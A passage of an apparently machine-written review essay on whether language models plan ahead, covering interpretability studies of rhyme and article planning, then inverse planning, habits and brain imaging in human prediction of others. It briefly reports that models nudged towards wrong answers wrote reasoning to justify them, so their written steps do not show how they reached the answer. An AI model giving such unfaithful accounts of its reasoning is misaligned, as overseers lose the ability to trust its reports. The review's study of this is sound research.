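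The original paper partly anticipates this criticism. It presents Centaur as a step towards a theory of cognition and says that researchers still have to translate the model into one. It also proposes examining Centaur's activations to find out how it processes information. The critics are right that none of the published tests of Centaur's choices settles the narrower question of whether it plans.

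Da Pelo and colleagues go further and conclude that Centaur does not carry out model-based evaluation, because nobody built an explicit table of transition probabilities into it and it produces its answer in a single forward pass. But the Sokoban networks had no built-in table either, and Taufeeque and colleagues found that one of them had learned how its moves could continue. Da Pelo and colleagues also count it against Centaur that its parameters don't change during the task. Ji-An and colleagues' tiny networks would fail that test too, although they learn from each reward by updating their running variables.

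Their experiment on the two-step task is weaker still. They gave five language models without Centaur's training a retrieved file about the task's rewards, and the models scored between 0.54 and 0.58, close to Centaur's 0.51 (lower is better). Da Pelo and colleagues took this as a sign that a model can score this well without any special resemblance to people. But the file included information about the reward on the current trial, which a person making the choice could not yet have known. When they removed it, the two models they retested scored 0.67 and 0.69, close to the 0.69 that comes from guessing between two options.

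They also say that their scores are not strictly comparable with Centaur's. They estimated the models' probabilities by asking for each of 300 choices 150 times, whereas Binz and colleagues read Centaur's probabilities directly. The experiment therefore gives little reason to think that an untrained model could match Centaur from the information people had.

A better test would look for the two quantities a planner has to combine on this task, the value of each planet and where each rocket usually goes. Researchers could give Centaur two versions of the same session that differ only in which rocket usually reaches which planet, then patch activations from one run into the other. If Centaur combines the two quantities, changing the routes should move its prediction towards rocket B when planet 1 looks better and towards rocket A when planet 2 does. If it relies on a fixed link between planets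 and rockets, the patch should have little effect. The researchers would also need to check that people change their choices when the routes change, because Centaur predicts people's choices, and an accurate prediction for a habitual player would stay the same.

Sun, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models*, grouped the internal features of a small model into 270 sets according to which tasks activated them. When they altered a set's activity, the model's output tended to change as they expected from the set's apparent function. They also used internal patterns from simulated experiments, including the two-step task, to suggest changes to psychologists' models, and the revised models predicted people's behavior better. This improvement is not evidence that the language model was planning, because a change can improve predictions by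 adding a habit, such as repeating the last choice.

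## Language models as predictors of people who plan

A language model begins with *pretraining*, in which it learns to predict the next *token* (a word or part of a word) in a huge collection of text. Training minimises

loss = −Σ log P(next token | all earlier tokens)

People wrote most of the text used in pretraining, and they usually had an aim. A lawyer sets out the facts she will need for her conclusion, and a poet who wants to end on "night" has to lead up to it. Pretraining is therefore imitation learning from people who plan at least some of the time. Like a chess database, the text mostly leaves out the options the writers rejected.

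A language model produces only one token per forward pass, but a plan can persist across passes because attention heads can read the activations computed at every earlier token. The model could therefore choose the last word of a line before starting the line, and use that choice as it writes. Rhyming verse is a convenient test because the rhyme restricts only how a line ends.

### Choosing the rhyme before the line

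In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) looked for such a plan in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model released in October 2024. They gave it the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They had expected the model to improvise, writing word by word and finding a rhyme only at the end of the line.

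To trace the computation, the researchers trained a more readable network to imitate parts of Haiku. Its 30 million units are called *features*. Few are active on any given text, and many respond to a recognisable concept, such as rabbits or a particular sound. The researchers identified which features had contributed to "rabbit", then tested their explanation by changing the corresponding activity in Haiku.

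At the line break, before Haiku had written any of the second line, features for the sound of "grab it" activated features for two possible endings, "rabbit" and "habit". When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features there, Haiku tended to end the line with "habit" instead. Injecting a feature for "green", taken from another poem, could produce a line that ended in "green" and didn't rhyme. Making this change at any other token had no effect.

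The planned word also shaped the words before it. The "rabbit" features activated features for comparisons, which helped produce the word "like". Suppressing "rabbit" led Haiku to write a different transition that suited "habit".

Lindsey and colleagues injected "rabbit" or "green" as the planned rhyme in a random sample of 25 poems, and Haiku ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases. For example, it completed a couplet about boxes of books with "Shelves lined with stories, vibrant and green." The 70% measures how reliably Haiku follows a plan that researchers give it, not how often it makes its own. The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they investigated. Haiku may not always plan, or their tool may have missed some features. They also say that their method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried,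 and that they selected successful examples to present.

This is good evidence of look-ahead, since a representation of a later word affects the words before it. Keeping two candidates active at once is closer to search. But the experiments don't show Haiku comparing the lines that "rabbit" and "habit" would lead to, and it may simply use whichever word is more strongly activated. The plan is also for a poem that the prompt requested, so it isn't evidence that Haiku has a goal of its own.

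### Useful traces and work done in advance

Activations can contain information about later words without any planning. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, distinguish two explanations for this information. In the first, *breadcrumbs*, a model reading a recipe might represent "dessert" because this helps predict the next word, and the same information happens to help with later words. In the second, *pre-caching*, the model computes something because it will help with a later word, even though it doesn't help with the next one.

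Ordinary training can produce pre-caching because reducing the error at a later token also adjusts the computation at earlier ones. Wu and colleagues removed this influence in what they call *myopic training*, so that each forward pass was trained only to improve its own prediction. If the myopic model predicts much worse than an ordinary one, pre-caching must have helped the ordinary model.

They first tried an artificial task. At each position n, a small network received a random number xₙ and a switch zₙ, which was either 0 or 1, and had to output

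yₙ = zₙ × [sin(10xₙ₋₁) + … + sin(10xₙ₋₁₀)] + (1 − zₙ) × xₙ

If the switch is off, the network only has to copy the current number. If it is on, the network needs the sines of the previous ten numbers, which are hard to compute all at once in two layers but easier to compute as each number arrives. The network learned to compute them early even when the switch was on only 1% of the time, so each sine had about a 90% chance of never being needed. Its error was 0.096, compared with 1.10 after myopic training and 1.26 for always answering zero.

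Myopic training reduced performance much less on ordinary text. The table shows the typical probability that each version of a model with GPT-2's design assigned to the correct token.

| Training | Loss | Typical probability |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.28 | 3.8% |
| Myopic | 3.40 | 3.3% |
| No access to earlier tokens | 5.33 | 0.5% |

Most of the benefit of earlier tokens therefore survived without pre-caching. But the difference between ordinary and myopic training grew with model size in Pythia models of up to 2.8 billion parameters. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) also found evidence for breadcrumbs in Gemma 2, a Google model. The features that helped most to predict tokens up to five positions further ahead tended not to be the pre-cached ones.

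These results are limited evidence about planning. Computing a sine in advance involves no choice between courses of action. A plan can also help with the next token. For example, a model that is going to write "accountant" needs "an" rather than "a" before it. Even myopic training would reward this plan, so GPT-2 might still make plans like Haiku's even though it does only slightly worse with myopic training.

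### From "an accountant" to a whole line

In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) used this choice of article as a test. They require a representation of a later word to cause the model to write both that word, which they call *forward planning*, and earlier words that suit it, which they call *backward planning*.

Five Qwen-3 models, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, completed prompts such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the expected answer is "an accountant". Since "a" is more common than "an", a model that doesn't look ahead will usually write "a". The two smallest models always wrote "a". Only the largest wrote "an" in more than 80% of the cases that required it.

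Features for words like "accountant" were active before the article. Setting them to zero made a correct "an" less likely, and multiplying them by five made "an" more likely where the model had failed. These planning features seem to work partly through other features that select the article, not only by raising the probability of "an" directly. When Hanna and Ameisen held the model's other features fixed while changing the planning features, the effects became much weaker.

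A model can know which word it plans to write without choosing earlier words that fit it. Given "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there", models with fewer than 14 billion parameters could work out that one dog remained, yet still wrote phrases like "there are 1 dog".

The same models planned little when they wrote couplets. The largest rhymed about 60% of the time, but it usually began the second line without having selected an ending. Near the end of that line, features that mark line endings caused the model to attend to the first line and retrieve the sound to rhyme with. Changing the rhyme features at the end of the first line could switch the rhyme, but the words in between did not make the new rhyme easier to reach. There were a few exceptions, such as a feature for "night" that activated before the model wrote "in the night".

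Gemma-2-2B, another small Google model, also seems to improvise. Nainani and colleagues gave it the line about the carrot, and it answered, "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." They found no feature that met their test for planning. The features for "habit" affected the output only when the model was about to write that word.

On programming problems, though, the same model sometimes planned. In one, it had to sort a list of pairs by their second elements. It wrote a comma after the list's name because it was going to specify position "1", which is the second position when counting from zero. When the researchers suppressed the features for "1", the model closed the bracket instead, and the program failed. The model could switch between planning and improvising within a single program, so it can be misleading to say in general that a model plans or doesn't.

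### Where the model keeps the rhyme

Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, concluded that planning is universal among the 23 open models they tested, which had 1 to 32 billion parameters. They measured the average difference in activations between lines that rhyme with "pain" and lines that rhyme with "sick", then added 1.5 times this difference to the activations at one token in a new line. They repeated this for other pairs of rhymes, and the models tended to switch from one rhyme to the other.

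The words in between often changed too. After a line ending in "wing", a Gemma model with 9 billion parameters wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When the researchers pushed it towards words like "night", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

They then tested whether the middle of a line already leads toward its rhyme. They deleted the first line and the last word of the second, and had the model supply a new last word. The remaining text didn't include the word to rhyme with, but in every model the new word fit the original rhyme more often than chance. Lines written under the intervention led to the new rhyme in the same way.

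This seems to contradict Hanna and Ameisen, who also studied Qwen-3 models. However, they kept pushing the model towards the new rhyme while it produced the last word, which may have hidden a small contribution from the words before it. In the couplets Maar and colleagues examined closely, the rhyme mostly influenced words towards the end of the line. Both results would make sense if these models often prepare a short final phrase but rarely a whole line.

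Another limitation of intervening on the last word of the first line is that it may act much like replacing "sick" with "pain" in the prompt. If the second line changes, the sound of the first line must have influenced it, but the model may not have chosen the second line's ending before starting to write it. Changing the activations at the line break better tests whether the model has stored a rhyme for later use.

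*Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) used probes to test whether models in the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families represent a coming rhyme in advance. In the largest model of each family, a probe predicted the rhyme better from activations at the line break than from activations at the next token. The rhyme was about eight tokens away on average, but on ordinary text a probe predicted the token eight places ahead no better than overall token frequencies did.

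But only one model used the information at the line break. In Gemma-3-27B, patching in line-break activations from a couplet with a different rhyme switched the ending to that rhyme in up to 63% of completions. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, the same patch had almost no effect at any layer, while patching the last word of the first line worked throughout. These two models seem to retrieve the rhyme sound from that word whenever they use it.

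The main patching results come from only five pairs of prompts, so the 63% has a wide 95% confidence interval, from 48% to 78%. Still, Maar and colleagues independently found that interventions at the line break had a marked effect in only two sizes of Gemma, one of them the same 27-billion-parameter model. Size alone can't explain this, because the Llama model is more than twice as large. The open models in these studies have at most 70 billion parameters, so today's leading models may plan further ahead than they do.

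### Do models treat people as planners?

A model can plan a rhyme without representing the poet. To predict a person by planning, it would need to represent what that person believes and wants, then work out what they would do.

Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, studied the first of these using short stories in which two characters each change an object, sometimes without seeing what the other does. By intervening on the model's activations, they found that it attaches internal labels to each character, object and state. When asked what a character believes, the model uses these labels to look back and retrieve the right state. If the story says that one character can see the other, another label helps the model update the observer's beliefs.

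Tracking people's beliefs helps predict what they will do, because they act on what they think is true. But a model can retrieve a traveller's belief that a bridge is open without working out which road he will take.

In *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) asked language models to predict and to simulate people's choices, and compared the answers with a large dataset of human decisions. The models, which included GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo and versions of Llama 3, represented people's choices as more rational than they are, and closer to expected-value theory, which multiplies each outcome by its probability and adds up the results.

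Suppose someone can have $50 for certain or a 60% chance of $100. The gamble has an expected value of $60, so the theory predicts that he will take it, but many people prefer the certain $50. If he does too, a model that predicts he will gamble represents him as a more consistent planner than he is.

Krueger had worried about this kind of error, in which an imitator learns people's planning without their limits. But forecasts that match a planner's choices don't show that the model computed and compared expected values. It may have learned from its training text that sensible people take the better bet. Liu and colleagues found that the models' assumptions resemble people's expectation that others will act rationally. A model might learn this assumption from what people write about one another, which may not match what they do. Centaur's improvement over plain Llama suggests that training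 on records of actual choices can correct much of the error.

It is unclear whether newer models make the same mistake, because recent studies mostly examine what models choose for themselves. *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025) describes the models' choices as consistent and rational. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) finds that models that reason at length before answering maximise expected gains unless told otherwise. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) compares reasoning and conversational models on risky choices, reports systematic differences from people, and advises caution in using models to simulate people.

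Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) found a more mixed pattern in economic and financial decisions. Larger or more advanced models gave more human-like answers to questions about preferences, but advanced large models often answered questions about beliefs rationally. None of these findings shows how well newer models forecast people, since a model could maximise its own expected gains and still predict correctly that a person will take the certain $50.

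### What makes language models look ahead?

The look-ahead in these models may come from learning to predict writers who plan. It may also come from the structure of text, since some words depend on later ones. Developers also train most models further after pretraining, which could add planning that did not come from prediction.

The first two explanations are hard to separate. A model is trained on text, not on the process of writing it, so the writer's planning can affect training only through the patterns it leaves in the text. The word "an" appears before "accountant" because the writer had already chosen the noun. To predict "an", the model has to anticipate the noun, whether we call this predicting a planner or learning English grammar.

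In the sine task, the network learned to pre-cache even though its data were random numbers that no agent produced. Pre-caching therefore doesn't require data from agents, though planning still might. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) found that models trained on strings from an artificial grammar mainly prepared for the next few tokens, while models trained to find paths stored more information about distant tokens. This suggests that how far ahead a model prepares depends on the task. But a planner would also produce a path to a destination, so this comparison doesn't separate the explanations either.

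A cleaner experiment would use two programs that write rhyming couplets. One would choose the last word first and then write a line leading up to it. The other would write the line with no ending in mind and then add a random word that rhymes. Researchers could train two identical networks, one on each program's couplets, and patch the activations at the line break. If both networks stored a rhyme there and used it, the rhyme scheme alone would be enough to explain this. If only the network trained on the first program did, the writer's planning would matter. That network might also predict the last word without storing a rhyme at the line break, because a line that leads up to "rabbit" gives more clues as it goes on.

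There is better evidence about later training. Maar and colleagues tested both the base version, which has only been through pretraining, and the instruction-tuned version of almost every model. Their interventions changed the rhyme and the words before it in both versions, but the effects were generally stronger after instruction tuning. Nainani and colleagues also found planning in the base version of Gemma-2-2B, which did as well as the tuned version on the improvised parts of programs but worse where planning was involved. They concluded that tuning refines planning rather than creating it.

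Pretraining therefore seems enough for some look-ahead. It is less certain how much tuning adds. Maar and colleagues' measures of planning rose with rhyming ability, so tuned models may score higher partly because they are better at writing verse on request. Nainani and colleagues used only problems the tuned model had solved, which put the base model at a disadvantage.

Reinforcement learning may encourage planning more strongly than pretraining does. During pretraining, a model that wrongly predicts "a" before "accountant" still receives the correct "an" from the training text and continues from there. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that this reduces the pressure to plan, as Bachmann and Nagarajan had argued about route-finding. A model trained by reinforcement learning on its own text has to continue from its mistakes. The hypothesis is plausible, but comparing base and instruction-tuned models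 doesn't test it, because instruction tuning need not involve reinforcement learning.

A model that writes out its reasoning and compares several routes has searched in its output, like the networks that learned to write out an A* search. Developers often use reinforcement learning to improve this kind of reasoning, so finding it in a finished model is weak evidence of what the model learned from prediction alone. The written steps also may not be how the model reached its answer. Maar and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which researchers nudged models towards a wrong answer and the models often wrote reasoning to justify it. In those cases, the model was probably already inclined towards that answer before it wrote the first step.

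## How people predict what others will do

People predict the actions of others who plan every day, and unlike a network trained only to forecast, they also make their own decisions. Since the 1980s, philosophers and psychologists have disagreed about whether people predict others with the same abilities they use to decide for themselves.

### Simulation and theory

In 1986, the philosophers Robert Gordon and Jane Heal independently proposed what is now called *simulation theory*, which Alvin Goldman and others developed further. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as Mental Simulation*, the theory holds that we predict other people by making decisions in a "pretend" context. To predict whether a traveller will turn left at a fork, an observer imagines standing there and wanting what the traveller wants. The observer then decides which way to go, but uses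 the decision as a prediction instead of acting on it.

The main rival to simulation theory is *theory-theory*, which says that people predict others by applying knowledge of how minds work. Much of this knowledge is tacit, and its central principle is that people's beliefs and desires cause their actions. An observer who knows what a traveller wants, and where the traveller thinks it is, can infer which way he will go at a fork without imagining himself there. Simulation theorists reply that we don't need general knowledge of how minds work, because we can reproduce other people's thinking in our own minds (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy).

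If simulation theory is right, people predict planners by planning. But a person who simulates others can already plan, whereas Hubinger and colleagues conjecture that a model comes to plan by learning to predict planners. A network trained only on forecasts has no decision-making of its own to reuse, so planning might be a much less convenient way for it to predict.

Under theory-theory, whether predicting other people requires planning depends on the theory the observer uses. An observer who assumes that people take the best route to what they want still has to work out which route is best, and that may require a search. Using the theory that commuters take the same train every morning only requires remembering the train.

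The two accounts also predict different mistakes. Someone who simulates another person should reproduce any quirk they share, even one he has never noticed in himself. If people consistently mispredict others who are just like them, they may be applying a mistaken theory. For example, people overestimate how rationally others will choose. A defender of simulation can reply that the observer imagined the situation badly, since it is hard to feel someone else's temptation or fatigue. *Folk Psychology* (2011) concludes that the available evidence makes simulation theory very implausible. But the psychologist Josef Perner, an early critic of simulation, later defended a hybrid of the two accounts. A hybrid seems to me a sensible starting point for the evidence below, because a person can simulate some choices and use a theory to predict others.

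### Inferring a goal by running a planner

Psychologists have turned the idea that people expect others to plan into a mathematical model. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, proposed that an observer infers someone's goal by asking which goals would lead a planner to act as that person did. Their model uses Bayes' rule:

P(goal | actions) ∝ P(actions | goal) × P(goal)

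The last term is the goal's probability before the observer sees anything. The middle term is the probability of the observed actions if the person has that goal, and a planner supplies it. For each possible goal, the planner works out the value of every available action, which is higher when the remaining route is shorter. It then converts these values into probabilities with a *softmax* rule:

P(action | goal) ∝ exp(value of action / T)

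T is called the temperature. The planner almost always takes the best action when T is low, but often takes worse ones when T is high, which allows for mistakes and detours.

Suppose a walker is equally likely to have goal A or goal B. Under A, a step left is worth 2 more than a step right, and under B it is worth 2 less. With T at 1, a walker with goal A is exp(2), or about 7.4, times as likely to step left as right, so he steps left 88% of the time. A walker with goal B steps left 12% of the time. Each observed step left therefore multiplies the odds in favour of A by about 7.4.

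To predict the next step, the observer averages the planner's predictions for the two goals, weighting each by its current probability. If the values stay the same from step to step, this gives:

| What the observer has seen | Probability of goal A | Probability that the next step is left |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 50% |
| One step left | 88% | 79% |
| Two steps left | 98% | 87% |

If T were 2, the first step would raise the probability of A to only 73%, because a noisier walker's steps are weaker evidence of his goal.

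If carried out literally, inverse planning requires more computation than ordinary planning, because the observer has to plan once for every goal the other person might have and then compare the results. Baker and colleagues describe it as significantly more difficult for this reason. They also suggest that people do it with the same machinery they use to make their own model-based choices, which is close to simulation theory.

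### How well the model matches people

Baker and colleagues tested their model in three experiments with animated "aliens" moving through simple mazes. In the first, 16 people watched an alien move towards one of three marked goals. The animation paused partway, and they rated how likely each goal was. In the second, another 16 people saw a longer path and judged which goal the alien had in mind at an earlier point. In the third, 23 people watched up to four complete journeys and predicted which of two routes the same alien would take from a new starting place.

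The researchers compared several versions of the model that differ in the goals an alien can have. The table shows how closely each version's answers correlated with people's, where 1 is a perfect correlation.

| Version of the model | Current goal | Earlier goal | Future route |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| The goal can change | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| A possible stop on the way | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
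| Only the latest move counts | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

The best version matches people very well in each experiment, but which version is best varies. In the third experiment, some aliens repeatedly made a detour through the same place, and people came to expect the detour from a new starting point too. The version with one fixed goal had a planner but considered the wrong goals, so it always predicted the direct route, and its answers had no relation to people's.

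In the first experiment, a version that used only the latest move did almost as well as the best one. Most paths pointed clearly towards one goal, so the two versions usually gave similar ratings. They differed mainly when an alien had walked around a wall instead of through a gap in it, and its latest moves fitted goals A and B equally well. People rated A nearly twice as likely as B, apparently because the gap was on the shortest route to B and an alien heading there would have used it. The latest-move version rated the two goals about equally likely.

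This is good evidence that people consider the whole path, including routes the alien could have taken but didn't. It is weaker evidence that people run a planner, because every version Baker and colleagues compared uses one. Even the latest-move version, which they built as a special case of inverse planning, relies on a planner to judge which goal a move favours.

An observer could also estimate the likelihood in Bayes' rule, the probability of a person's movements given a goal, without planning. He might remember from experience how people usually move when they want something on the far side of a wall. Or he might assume that people seldom go out of their way, and check by eye whether the path bends away from each goal. In a small maze seen from above, either method could give nearly the same probabilities as a planner. ToMnet, the network trained on simulated agents, also had no built-in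 planner, yet it predicted the behavior of agents that plan.

Baker and colleagues cite experiments in which infants 6 to 12 months old seemed to expect a moving shape to take an efficient path to its goal, even after its surroundings changed. The psychologists who ran some of these experiments explained the results without assuming that infants think about beliefs or desires.

*Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) extended the approach to infer what someone wants, believes and has seen together. Suppose a traveller walks past a shop, looks around the corner and then comes back to the shop. A natural explanation is that he wanted something better, thought it might be around the corner and saw that it wasn't. An observer using inverse planning would have to consider combinations of desires and beliefs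 to reach this explanation, which makes the calculation longer still. Stored knowledge and approximations would therefore save the observer even more work here than in the mazes.

### Expecting habits

Modeling someone as a planner is a mistake when they are acting from habit. *Plans, Habits, and Theory of Mind* (Gershman, Gerstenberg and colleagues, 2016) tested whether people account for habit when they predict what others will do. The study showed 264 people a map on which a commuter took the shortest available route home either twice or eight times. Then a shortcut opened. If people think that repetition creates habits, they should be less confident that the commuter will take the shortcut after eight trips than after two.

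People were only slightly less likely to predict that he would take the shortcut after eight trips (86%) than after two (94%). They may well be too confident that others will take shortcuts. Gershman and colleagues cite a study of virtual mazes in which most people overlooked half of the new shortcuts after repeating a route nine times.

When the researchers told a second group that the commuter might have formed a habit, they thought he was more likely to keep to his old route the longer he had used it, though their estimates levelled off at around 50%. A third group read almost the same instructions without any mention of habit, and their estimates did not reliably rise with repetition. People evidently know that repetition creates habits, but they don't always think of this when predicting a route.

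Simulation could explain this. An observer can imagine having the commuter's map and destination, but can't easily imagine having his habit, so when the observer decides what he would do in the commuter's place, he chooses the shortcut. Theory-theory can also explain the result, if people's theory of behavior treats finding one's way as planning.

People were much more likely to expect someone to act out of habit in a story about a door. A man starting a new job learns that his office door will jam if he turns the knob counter-clockwise. In one version, the knobs at his home turn clockwise, and in the other they turn counter-clockwise. People rated which way he would turn the office knob, from 0 (definitely counter-clockwise) to 100 (definitely clockwise). In later experiments, the story also included the man either hurrying or hesitating.

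| What people knew about the moment | Knobs at home turn clockwise | Knobs at home turn counter-clockwise |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | 83 | 41 |
| He was late and acted at once | 85 | 33 |
| He was early and hesitated first | 84 | 64 |

When the man's habit conflicted with the warning, people leaned towards predicting that he would jam the door, even though he knew better. If he hesitated, they expected him to get it right. They also expected more mistakes if he was preoccupied with a meeting than if he was focused. These predictions match psychologists' findings that people actually plan less when distracted and that faster choices tend to be more habitual.

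The difference between the two stories has several possible causes. Turning a knob is a brief, everyday action, while driving home takes many steps. The door story also mentioned the knobs at home, which may have prompted people to think about habit. Gershman and colleagues consider both possibilities. In either case, the observers could predict the mistake from the man's past behaviour, without working out a plan for him.

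### Predicting people from short scripts

Routines include habits and *scripts*, which are short sets of rules such as "wait for the green light, then cross". Jha, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Others' Minds as Code*, point out that we can predict what a pedestrian at a crossing will do without knowing where he is going. Their program, ROTE, predicts what agents will do by inferring their scripts.

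ROTE first shows a language model a record of what an agent has done and asks for short computer programs that would behave in the same way. It collects 30 of these and weighs them with Bayes' rule:

P(program | actions) ∝ P(actions | program) × P(program)

This has the same form as inverse planning, but a program takes the place of the goal and the planner. The action a program predicts gets a probability of 1 − ε, and the other actions share ε equally. If ε is 0.1 and there are six possible actions, the predicted action gets 90% and each of the others gets 2%. Whenever one program predicts an action correctly and another doesn't, the odds in favour of the first over the second rise by a factor of 45. ROTE then runs the programs and combines their predictions, giving more weight to the likelier programs.

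Jha and colleagues tested ROTE in a grid world with walls and coloured blocks, using ten kinds of agent they had written. Some patrolled the grid by simple rules, while three used A* search to plan their routes. The researchers also asked ten people to act out the same ten behaviours. A third test used a simulated household, where ROTE had to predict which of 19 tools a robot would use next.

The researchers compared ROTE with three other methods. One asked a language model for the next action. Another, AutoToM, used a language model to suggest goals and beliefs, then applied inverse planning. The third was *behaviour cloning*, a form of imitation learning, for which they trained a network similar to ToMnet in the grid world. ROTE was significantly more accurate than behaviour cloning in all three tests. The table gives the best accuracy reported for each of the other methods, using any of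 three small language models.

| Method | Scripted agents, next ten actions | People, next ten actions | Household robot, next tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROTE | 52.2% | 32.9% | 53.7% |
| Asking a language model | 34.0% | 17.6% | 33.3% |
| Inverse planning (AutoToM) | 20.2% | 15.6% | 5.0% |
| Random guessing | 16.7% | 16.7% | 5.3% |

The inverse planner did no better than guessing at predicting people or the robot. With two of the three language models, it scored exactly zero in every test. This looks more like a failure of the implementation than a fair test of inverse planning, which had closely matched people's judgements in Baker and colleagues' mazes. ROTE's results show that scripts can work well, but the comparison gives little evidence of how well a good inverse planner would have done.

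The people in this test were also following scripts, because the researchers had told them which behaviours to perform. A method that looks for scripts therefore had an advantage it might not have with people pursuing their own aims.

### Scripts in new places, and human observers

A script can apply in places where the observer has never seen the agent. Jha and colleagues gave ROTE 20 steps of a scripted agent's behavior in one grid, then moved the agent to a different grid and had ROTE predict its next ten actions. ROTE kept the same programs and weights. It was less accurate than in the original grid, but significantly more accurate than all the other methods.

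A rule such as "follow the wall counter-clockwise" works in both grids without comparing routes, so this success is not evidence of planning. A script can still involve planning, since a program can include a route search as one of its steps, but ROTE's instructions encouraged short, fast programs, which makes elaborate searches less likely.

The researchers also asked 25 observers to predict how another person would move in the grid world. ROTE's accuracy was similar to the observers' overall, although they had seen three extra examples of the behaviour and had to predict only five steps. ROTE did better on repetitive behaviour, such as moving up when possible and otherwise down. The observers did better when a player had a goal, such as moving all the pink blocks to a corner.

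The observers also did better than ROTE at predicting a clockwise patrol, which follows a simple rule. Their advantage therefore may not come only from working out what the player needed to do next while ROTE looked for a pattern. Jha and colleagues say that the distinction between goals and repetition doesn't explain all the differences, and that ROTE might match the observers if it used a more capable language model. They leave open whether people's reasoning about others resembles ROTE's programs.

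### When people work through someone else's options

People seem most ready to treat others as planners when the goal is clear and a better option is easy to see, as in the mazes and on the commuter's map. They expect routine behavior when an action is small and familiar, especially if the person is hurried or distracted. *People Evaluate Agents Based on the Algorithms That Drive Their Behavior* (Bigelow and Ullman, 2025) cites further work suggesting that people notice when others rely on scripts or habits that are closer to look-up tables than to planning.

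Observers can also reuse earlier conclusions about people they know well, without thinking through those people's options again. In *Theory of mind on demand* (2026), participants explained their predictions about friends and relatives by citing habits and preferences as well as goals and beliefs. One participant inferred that a friend prefers blonde women because all his girlfriends had been blonde.

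The amount of computation required may influence the choice of method. ROTE took longer than simpler methods to make its first prediction because it had to write and test its programs. After that, it could run them with little computation for as many steps as needed. If people face a similar trade-off, it would make sense for them to learn the routines of people they predict often, and to reason about goals when they meet a stranger or something changes.

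However, most of this evidence concerns how observers think other people choose, which may differ from how the observers make their predictions. Someone can expect a commuter to plan and still predict his route at a glance, because one route is obviously shorter. Researchers could test whether observers plan when predicting others by asking them to predict a skilled player's moves in positions that require more and more look-ahead. If observers work through the player's options, they should take longer as the required look-ahead grows, and a distracting second task should hurt their predictions most in the deepest positions. If they recognise familiar patterns instead, depth should matter much less than how often they have seen similar positions.

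## Brain recordings and the evolution of social prediction

If simulation theory is right, predicting someone else's choice should engage the brain circuits people use to make their own choices. Neuroscientists have looked for this overlap in people, monkeys and rats.

### Learning what someone else will choose

Suzuki, Harasawa and colleagues (2012), in *Learning to Simulate Others' Decisions*, scanned 36 people with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures blood oxygen as an indirect sign of neural activity. In the first task, people chose between two pictures. One picture won on 75% of trials and the other on the rest, which people had to learn from experience. The prize for each picture appeared on the screen and changed at random, so the less reliable picture was sometimes the better bet. In the second task, they watched another player play the same game and earned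 a fixed reward for each choice they predicted correctly. The other player was a computer program, though they thought it was a person.

Most people avoided risk when they chose for themselves, but their predictions matched the behaviour of the program, which was indifferent to risk. In a further experiment with 22 people, predictions also matched the behaviour of a program that avoided risk. People were therefore not simply predicting what they would have chosen.

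In the model that best explained the predictions, the observer keeps an estimate, p, of how likely the other player thinks picture A is to win. Two errors correct this estimate after each trial. If the player chooses A, the update is roughly

new p = p + a × (outcome − p) + b × (1 − predicted probability of choosing A)

The outcome is 1 if A wins and 0 if it doesn't, and a and b set how fast the observer learns. Suppose p is 0.6, but B offers a much larger prize, so the observer gives only a 30% chance that the player will choose A. The player chooses A and wins. The first error is 0.4 and the second is 0.7. With a at 0.2 and b at 0.1, p rises to 0.6 + 0.08 + 0.07 = 0.75. (The full model also rescales the second error.)

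People use the first kind of error to learn from their own rewards. Activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex (vmPFC), an area low on the inner surface of the frontal lobes, tracked this error in both tasks. The second kind arises only when people predict someone else, and activity in other parts of the frontal cortex tracked it. Suzuki and colleagues concluded that people reuse their own way of valuing options, then refine their predictions by watching what the other person does. This fits a hybrid of simulation and theory better than it fits pure simulation.

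### Regions that swap roles

Nicolle, Klein-Flügge and colleagues (2012) asked in *An Agent Independent Axis for Executed and Modeled Choice* whether some brain regions handle one's own preferences and others handle other people's. They paired 20 people so that one member of each pair preferred to wait for a larger payment and the other preferred a smaller payment sooner. Each person learned their partner's preferences, then chose between such payments during an fMRI scan, sometimes for themselves and sometimes as their partner would have chosen.

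For each region, the researchers tested whether activity followed the difference in value between the two payments, as judged by the person in the scanner or by the partner. They found that two neighbouring regions swapped roles, the vmPFC and an area above it, the dorsomedial prefrontal cortex (dmPFC):

| Task | Values followed by the vmPFC | Values followed by the dmPFC |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing for oneself | one's own | the partner's |
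| Choosing for the partner | the partner's | one's own |

The vmPFC tracked whichever preferences mattered for the current choice, and the dmPFC tracked the rest. This may explain why Suzuki and colleagues found prediction signals in the vmPFC, since the choice people made in that study's second task was a prediction.

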